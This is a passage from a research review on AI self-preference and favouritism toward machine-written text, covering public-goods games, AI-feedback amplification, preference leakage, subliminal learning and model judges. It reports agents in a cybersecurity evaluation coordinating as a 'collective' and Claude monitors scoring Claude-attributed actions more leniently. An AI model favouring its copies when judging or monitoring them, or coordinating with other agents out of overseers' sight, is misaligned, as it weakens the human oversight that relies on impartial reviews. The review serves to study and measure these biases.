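| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models instructed to be selfish contributed 2 to 3 points more when they were told they were playing themselves, as the evidential argument predicts. Models with the collective instruction contributed less, which the argument doesn't predict, since a copy with the same instruction ought to be an ideal partner. With no instruction, being told they were playing themselves raised contributions by at most about half a point. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, where selfish Llama and Qwen models contributed less when told they were playing themselves.

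The name may have weakened whatever instruction the model had, which would explain why it pushed selfish and collective models in opposite directions. The prompts give some support to this reading. The instruction came before the sentence about the opponent when the prompt said "another AI agent" but after it when the prompt used a name, so the two conditions differed in more than the opponent's identity.

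The models also may not have known that the name was theirs. The prompt told GPT-4o that its counterpart would be GPT-4o, but not that it was itself GPT-4o, and Lehr and colleagues had found that GPT-4o behaved as if it didn't know its name when accessed through OpenAI's API. Adding a condition that named a rival model would show whether any specific name has the same effect.

In a third study, each model actually played three copies of itself. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more in a round when told it was doing so, and Llama up to 1.5 more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen also contributed more, but Llama contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Long and Teplica are uncertain why the name matters, and suggest that models may be responding to the thought that their opponent reasons as well as they do. No version included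 a human opponent, so the studies can't show that a model treats its copies better than it treats people.

### Agents that called themselves a collective

In July 2026, agents on separate tasks in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation shared discoveries through a makeshift message board, took on one another's goals and at times called themselves a "collective", as Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. These events have several possible explanations. The copies may have recognized a common cause, but sharing discoveries also helps an agent pursuing only its own task. One agent could have introduced the word "collective" and others copied it from what they read, or the word could have served as the kind of group label that Soffer and colleagues found to increase conformity.

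The agents could also talk to one another, so they didn't need focal points. Researchers would have to rerun the evaluation with a change to separate these causes, such as having people or a different model send some of the messages, because a single incident provides no comparison.

### Separating convention from liking

None of these experiments let an agent choose its partner. They show that an agent seeking points would often have good reason to choose a copy, but not that agents do so, or why. A direct test would show the agent how often it had matched a copy and a person so far in a matching game, then let it choose one of them as its partner.

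One version would show each player the same ten options under private code names, in a private random order. Players would then have no focal point, so every pair should match about 10% of the time. An agent that had chosen copies for the points should become indifferent between copies and other partners. Shuffling the order alone would not be enough, because agents still agreed on a letter when Ashery and colleagues did that.

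In another version, people would learn the convention. On the 12 questions used by Ballestero and colleagues, a person who had memorized the models' most common answers would match a model about 64% of the time, up from about 30%. A person who practiced enough with one model might match it as often as its copies do. If the agent had matched the person as often as the copy and still chose the copy, the convention couldn't be the reason.

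The third version would reward players for giving different answers. Two firms that use AI to screen job applicants face a similar problem, because they make better hires if one screener relies on CVs and the other on cover letters than if both rely on the same document. Copies are poor partners in this version because they gave the same answer 27% of the time when they were trying to differ, compared with 8% for two different models. An agent that wants points should therefore avoid its copies, while one that likes its copies should still choose them, even though it would earn less.

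## Training on AI feedback and synthetic text

Two copies of a model often name the same color or city because they had the same training. Training may also affect how models respond to machine-written text, since developers now train new models partly on the output of older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data, meaning text written by a language model, among the models' training material. A model that learns from other models what a good answer looks like might come to favor machine writing, and later models trained on its output might pick up that preference.

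### Two routes and two results

Machine output enters training by imitation or as feedback. In imitation, a developer has one model write answers and trains another to predict them token by token. A model also learns to imitate machine-written web pages if they end up in its training data. In AI feedback, a model judges answers. The developer then usually trains a reward model, a network that learns to give higher scores to the answers the judge preferred, and trains the new model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the new model directly on the judged pairs of answers.

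A model trained on AI feedback or synthetic text may write in a machine style, prefer that style when it judges, or both. Such training directly shapes what the model writes but doesn't directly train it to choose between two texts. The model could still develop a preference for machine style because it can easily predict text in its own style, though the evidence that predictability causes a preference is limited. The effect is more direct when a developer trains a model as a judge on an older judge's verdicts, since the new judge learns the old one's preferences along with its skills.

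Most experiments measure only how often a model writes in machine style or only how often it picks machine text in a blind test, but researchers need both measurements to tell the two results apart.

### How training can amplify a small preference

Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, one in machine style and one in human style, and picks the machine style 60% of the time. Reward models usually assume that an answer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two rewards:

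P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues use this formula to describe a biased judge, and split the difference into a quality gap and a bias. With equally good answers, only the bias is left:

reward gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Developers usually also penalize the new model for moving away from the model it started as:

training goal = average reward − b × distance from the starting model

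Here b is the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model that does best on this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / b). The odds of machine style therefore become:

new odds = starting odds × exp(0.405 / b)

The table shows how often the trained model would write in machine style, depending on how often it did so at the start.

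| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

If the penalty weight b is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to write in either style, training makes it write in machine style exactly as often as the judge picks that style. With a weaker penalty, even a mild preference in the judge leads the model to write in machine style almost all the time.

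The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the judge's preference exactly, that the preference is equally strong for every question, and that training continues until the model reaches the best possible result. It also treats style as a choice between two options. The values of b are meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b.

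The most important assumption is that both styles are equally good. If the human-style answers were better by 0.6 in reward, the gap would be 0.405 − 0.6 = −0.195, and with b at 0.5 the share of machine style would fall from 50% to 40%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find a similar condition for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. To a first approximation, training increases a behavior if answers that show it get a higher average reward than answers that don't. The bias in their analysis comes from human raters, so amplification doesn't require an AI judge.

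### Judges that favor their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge model scores models trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of answers to train versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B that had no previous chat training. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against one another on questions from two benchmarks.

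For each student, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers in the pair:

leakage = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

They then averaged the result over the two students. For example, if each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and the leakage score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

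That is about what happened with GPT-4o and Gemini, whose Mistral students produced a score of 23.6%. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar text, in which case their preferences would cancel out in this comparison.

Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

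| Judge's relation to the student's teacher | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8 |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text generated the training data for a second Mistral model. The judge favored the second model almost as much as the first, so whatever features it favored persisted through two rounds of training.

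The judges apparently didn't recognize their students. When asked to identify a student's answers, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to guessing. A small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher.

Many of those traces were in the style and layout. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time, and used the newer Gemini 2.0 as a judge. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was changed, to 9.8% when the formatting was removed and to 11.2% when the wording was changed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference. This is some evidence against familiar wording as the main cause, though changing the style inevitably changes some words too.

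AI feedback had a much weaker effect than imitation. When Li and colleagues first trained a student on human-written data and then used DPO with each teacher's verdicts, leakage was 5.2%. It was −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. The small effect of feedback is consistent with the amplification calculation, because training can only multiply a style the model already produces, and here the teacher was choosing between two answers by a student that had learned from human writing. A longer run, or a student that already sometimes wrote in the teacher's style, might give a different result.

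All of these scores measure how students write. The judges' preferences never changed, and no student acted as a judge, so the experiment can't show that synthetic text makes a model prefer machine writing. Both answers in each pair also came from models trained on machine text.

### What shared training data does to judging

Chen, Wang and colleagues come closer because they trained models and then used them as judges. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat, and had each model compare its own answers with the other's. The table uses their usual measure, which compares each judge with three other models.

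| Version | Llama's self-preference (points) | Qwen's self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| After training on the same data | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Developers' own chat versions | 6.1 | 7.6 |

Training both models on the same data reduced their self-preference, while the chat version trained by Qwen's developer showed more of it than the original. The data used after initial training therefore seems to affect self-preference, though the developers' versions differed in training method as well as data.

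This doesn't show that shared data makes models fairer to human writers. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat conversations, so both models were trained to imitate the same machine. If they came to write alike and prefer similar answers, each might favor its own answers over the other's less often, but both could still prefer machine text to human text. This measure can't detect that preference. Adding human-written answers to the comparisons would show whether self-preference had fallen or had spread to other machines' text.

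Some self-preference remained even after both models had trained on the same conversations. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between the models from their initial training on web text persist.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that removing every text that expresses a preference may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher model that preferred a certain animal wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to favor the same animal. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started training from different random weights, and gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start would matter.

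Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student models had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo series. For each comparison, they counted how many students favored the animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
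|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

All four shares were well above chance, so a preference can pass between unrelated models, though usually in a much weaker form.

Part of the explanation is that the numbers were partly related to the preference. Tang and colleagues made new sequences by drawing numbers at random, with the same frequencies as in the teacher's output. Training on these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The teacher's preference had changed how often it wrote certain numbers, and training on those frequencies moved the student toward a similar preference.

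Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and reports that it disappears with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in one Pythia model. The LoRA study also found that the effect depended heavily on whether the student saw the same kind of prompt in training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, such as a preference for a different color.

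A preference for machine text could in principle spread the same way. If a judge that favors machine prose writes training data for a new model with the same starting weights, the new model might learn to favor it too, even if the data contains no reviews, comparisons or mentions of AI. This would differ from preference leakage, where the student picks up a writing style that its teacher favors.

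The experiments on animal preferences don't show that models pass on a preference for machine text. Researchers deliberately gave the teachers a strong preference, and none of these studies tested one for machine text. Transfer from teacher to student also can't explain where such a preference first came from. Because transfer between unrelated models is weak, it probably doesn't explain why a Qwen model would choose GPT-4's advertisements, though it could help explain why models in one family share tastes. To test whether a preference for machine text transfers, researchers could train a teacher to favor machine prose, have it write number sequences, and see whether a student trained on them chose machine-written advertisements more often.

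### Forces in the other direction

Human feedback can offset an AI judge's preference for machine-written text, but a large share of the feedback may have to come from people. In the product test by Laurito and colleagues, people chose GPT-4's advertisements 36% of the time and models chose them 89% of the time. If a developer trained a reward model on such comparisons, with half of the verdicts from people and half from models, the machine version would win 62.5% of the time, for a reward gap of 0.51 in its favor. People would have to supply about 74% of the verdicts to bring the gap to zero.

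Human feedback can also favor machine style. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, so training on those choices alone would favor the machine version. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), human raters also preferred answers with a planted bias, because the biased answers tended to be better.

Mixing judges from different developers helps with some biases. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families. But a panel can't average out a preference that its members share. If four judges from four families each add 8 points to all machine text and 5 more to their own family's, averaging their scores cuts the own-family bonus from 5 points to 1.25 but leaves the 8 points unchanged. A shared preference matters more in training than in a one-off ranking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes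 the general point that attaching an optimizer to a biased judge creates a different problem from the bias itself, because the optimizer searches for whatever the judge overrates.

Developers can also filter the training data. Li and colleagues mixed a teacher's answers with human-written text or with other models' answers. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Halving the amount of synthetic text should therefore reduce leakage but not eliminate it.

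Another option is to correct the judge before it gives feedback, though some corrections work much better than others. Lehr and colleagues found that telling models to be neutral and unbiased did little. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on GPT-4 when it judged models that had learned from its text. Using human preferences as the standard, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its student than wrongly favored the other model. The gap was 17.8 points without a prompt about the bias and 18.3 with one. Estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting its scores cut the gap to 7.3.

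Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of overall. That reduction may not be enough in training. It would bring the judge that picks machine style 60% of the time down to about 57%. With b at 0.1, the trained model would still write in machine style 94% of the time, down from 98%.

Stronger methods change the judge or the reward. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) altered a model's internal activity while it judged news summaries. This reversed up to 97% of the cases in which the model chose its own summary without justification, and it worked better than prompting or DPO. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. The equivalent for machine style would be to subtract 0.405 from the reward of every answer in that style. That would be correct only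 if the whole gap were bias, and subtracting too much would train the model away from good answers that happened to be in machine style.

### What developers measure

Anthropic now tests for one kind of self-preference before releasing a model, because it uses Claude models to review the behavior of other Claude models. In the test described in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude models score the safety of an agent's actions, and the prompt attributes the same record of those actions either to Claude or to another company's model. A small model that wasn't among the judges produced all the records, so the judges couldn't be responding to their own text.

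Anthropic found measurable favoritism in Claude Haiku 4.5, especially when prompted with a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored records attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, though of only 0.1 points.

Both names belong to machines, as in the labeling experiment by Chae and colleagues, so a model could score zero and still prefer machine prose in every blind comparison with human prose. The cards also don't report what the scores would be without training against the bias, so readers can't tell whether a low score results from such training.

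Anthropic has also tested 16 models from several developers for self-preferential bias. Its Bloom tool generated the test scenarios automatically, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, objects to relying so heavily on evaluators from one model family, whose agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The objection is stronger when the bias being tested is favoritism toward that family.

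### Over several generations

If each new model starts from the previous one and learns from the same judge, the amplification repeats. If the judge picks machine style 60% of the time and b is 0.5, the share of machine style would rise from 50% to 69%, then 84%, then 92%, while the judge's own preference stays at 60%. In practice a developer might replace the judge with the newest model, and the calculation can't predict how strongly that model would prefer machine style.

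The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own judgments of its own answers. It also cites an experiment in which political bias increased over repeated training cycles. Li and colleagues tracked a style through two rounds of imitation but used the same judge each time. No published experiment seems to have tracked a model's preference for machine text over human text through several generations of training.

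Such an experiment could start three series of models from the same point. Each generation would learn from the verdicts of the previous generation in the first series, the original judge in the second, and people in the third. After each round, researchers would count how often the model wrote in machine style and have it choose between unlabeled human and machine texts. Every round would use the same texts, written before the experiment began. If models in the first series wrote increasingly like machines but kept making the same choices, training would be spreading the style without strengthening the preference. If their choices also shifted further toward machine text than those of models trained by the original judge, the preference would be reinforcing itself from one generation to the next.

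## Whether more capable models favor machines less

Greater capability could make models favor machine text less or more. A model judging a proof has less need to rely on familiar wording if it can check the proof itself, so better judges should favor machines less. But more capable models are also better at recognizing who wrote a text, working out whom they are dealing with and matching another model's choices. If those abilities cause the favoritism, it should grow as models improve.

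More capable models seem to rely less on some shortcuts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026, although all five judges tested still had a bias related to answer length.

Because position bias has declined, older and newer judges are also harder to compare. In the earlier calculation, a 90% preference was measured as 58% because position decided 80% of the choices. If position decides only 10%, the same preference is measured as 86%, so a newer judge can look far more biased even though its underlying preference is the same.

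### Why a better model should choose itself more often

Chen and colleagues tested 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model compared its own answers with those of the same seven comparison models, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

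A fair judge would show the same pattern. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each judge 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where its own answer is correct | 30 | 90 |
| Times it picks its own correct answer | 24 | 88 |
| Pairs where its own answer is wrong | 70 | 10 |
| Times it picks its own wrong answer | 21 | 8 |
| Total picks for itself | 45 | 96 |
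| Total mistakes | 27 | 10 |

The stronger model picks itself more than twice as often as the weaker one does, but makes far fewer mistakes. A perfect judge would have picked the stronger model 90 times.

Of the stronger model's 96 picks for itself, 88 (92%) are justified, compared with 24 of 45 (53%) for the weaker model. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in mathematics, where 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's picks for itself and 52% of Llama 3.2 3B's were justified.

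However, the stronger model in the example backs its own wrong answer in 8 of 10 cases (80%), while the weaker one does so in 21 of 70 (30%). A model can therefore make fewer harmful choices overall and still be harder to correct when it is wrong.

### When a strong model is wrong

Chen and colleagues found this problem in some of their larger models. A high rate can still come from bad grading, so the table also gives Roytburg and colleagues' measure of the excess over the rate for other models' wrong answers. The two studies score verdicts differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

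| Judge | Mathematics: backs own wrong answer (%) | Mathematics: excess (points) | General knowledge: backs own wrong answer (%) | General knowledge: excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | −1.5 | 53.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2 | 20.0 | 73.5 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7 | −5.1 | 30.1 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | −3.8 | 73.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5 | −1.6 | 47.6 | −5.9 |
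| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6 | 1.4 | 46.9 | 0.9 |

In mathematics, the excess clearly increases with model size only in the Qwen series, while in general knowledge it does so in both Qwen and Llama. The trend is most consistent across developers in programming, where the excess is close to zero for the smallest model in each series and between 8 and 10 points for the largest.

The 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B is less alarming than it looks because it is an average that gives seven rivals equal weight. The model always backed its own wrong answer against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The 100% results probably come from very few questions, since weak rivals are seldom right when a strong model is wrong. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 wrong answers from this model in mathematics.

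A strong model's few remaining errors may also be unusually convincing. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and they got similar but noisier results. The judge's agreement with the answer therefore can't easily explain the excess, but the judge could still prefer its own way of arguing.

### Twenty models and equally good answers

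Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Yang and colleagues relied on their pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The cutoff for equal quality was 0.25 points, less than the average difference of 0.54 points between the two scorers' ratings of the same answer. But the main conclusions held under both stricter and looser cutoffs.

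Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times:

bias = share of pairs where it picks its own answer − share where it picks a designated answer by another model

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias toward its own answers, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias toward other models' answers, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. In each calculation, the second number is the share from pairs that exclude the judge's own answers. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

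To measure how well the models could judge, the researchers gave each one 100 pairs of answers with scores at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavored themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Yang and colleagues write that stronger models often have larger biases, but in the published figures judging ability and bias have a correlation of only about 0.17, which could easily be chance.

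A bias near zero can also mean that a model isn't really judging the answers. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it picked the better answer only 51% of the time. It almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, so it had little chance to show any preference.

Size alone can't explain these differences. Three DeepSeek models in the study each have 671 billion parameters, yet their biases were 0.024 for V3, 0.226 for the later V3.2 and −0.097 for the reasoning model R1. Some difference in how DeepSeek trained or designed them must matter, but the comparison doesn't identify it. R1's figure is weak evidence because the model picked the better answer only 55% of the time.

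Yang and colleagues had four models with a strong bias toward themselves compare answers on one quality at a time. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been much smaller.

### Models released in 2026

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested two recent models from each of four developers. All eight answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work, and each then ranked the eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The researchers compared the judge's rank for its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges:

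bias = average rank from other judges − rank from the judge itself

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2 positions. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average.

| Developer | Stronger model | Bias | Cheaper or smaller model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
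| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 |

By the researchers' general classification, the stronger model had the larger bias in every pair except Google's. But on these medical questions, the judges ranked Terra's answers above Sol's and Flash's above Gemini Pro's. If capability is instead measured by the quality of these answers, the better model still has the larger bias in three of the four pairs, but the exception is OpenAI's. Four pairs are too few to settle whether more capable models are more biased, and some pairs mix models of different generations.

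The measure also limits how much self-preference a strong writer can show. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges already placed that answer second on average. It could therefore move its answer up by only about one position, and it did so almost every time. Its true preference may be stronger than 0.97 suggests, or it may have ranked its answer correctly. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their check by physicians, so the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

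Naming the author of every answer reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. Newer models' better recognition of their own answers therefore doesn't seem to make them favor themselves more, unless they had already recognized those answers without the names. Popov's filename tests, also on recent models, found little extra favoritism when the family name was correct. The bias was about half as large when the models judged simulated conversations with patients, so its size varies with the task even for the same judges.

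A better writing model can widen the gap between model judges and people even if the judges stay the same. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM evaluator chose the reasoning model's story over the alternative in 59 of 60 pairs, while people gave the reasoning models 58% of their votes. The reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, to predict, which is evidence against familiar wording as the cause of the evaluator's preference.

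Measured self-preference could also fall because models are becoming more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. If judges' preferences converge too, each judge will rank its own answer much as the others do, even if they all favor machine text.

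Most of this evidence therefore can't show whether newer models favor machines over people. The summary rankings by Liu and colleagues suggest some newer models don't, at least where content matters more than style. Repeating the shopping test by Laurito and colleagues with current models would be a more direct check, and using the original advertisements would keep the writers constant.

### What more reasoning changes

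Reasoning effort is easier to isolate than size or training because researchers can vary it within one model. Chen and colleagues had judges either give a verdict immediately or reason step by step first. They also tested versions of the same models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The table shows how often judges favored their own wrong answers in mathematics.

| Judge | No reasoning (%) | Step by step (%) | Long-reasoning version (%) |
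|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

Reasoning helped in both series. The first two columns are the cleaner comparison, because the long-reasoning versions also had different training. But a judge that reasons may just be better at spotting errors from any source. When Roytburg and colleagues compared how judges treated their own wrong answers and those of other models, reasoning had no consistent effect, and the Qwen models tended to favor themselves more.

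Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on instructions that a program can check. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, differences well within the margin of error. Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three effort levels. Its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%.

A rising ratio doesn't necessarily mean more harmful choices. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of failures, whether its own or other models'. With more reasoning, it wrongly passes 16% of its own and 10% of the others'. Its ratio rises from 1 to 1.6, although it makes fewer mistakes in its own favor. The judge has become better at catching its own errors, but the growing difference matters when it is used to rank models.

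Reasoning can also lead a model to avoid the choice. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models subjective decisions in which one option was connected to the model itself. More reasoning reduced the bias of Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The bias fell because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly among the options. That finding comes from one model, and it may not apply where the model can't decline or doesn't know which option is its own.

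### Why an even split can hide a preference

The newest models tested by Chen (2026) divided points almost evenly between groups, but they may not be neutral in other tasks. With ten points and two recipients, five each is an obvious fair answer. An agent that follows the rule of splitting evenly will give five each even if it has a fairly strong preference for one recipient.

A shopping assistant that must recommend one product can't split its answer evenly between two. Choosing the one with the machine-written advertisement looks reasonable every time, and a bias appears only over many choices. An assistant that handles each request separately can't detect that it has picked the machine version 80 times out of 100.

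Researchers could rule out an equal split by giving the agent 11 indivisible points. The most even split is then 6 to 5, so the agent has to decide who gets the extra point. If one recipient is an AI and the other a human, and researchers balance the order in which they appear, an agent with no preference should give each the extra point about half the time. An agent that gave it to the AI in 80 of 100 trials would have a preference that the ten-point version couldn't reveal.
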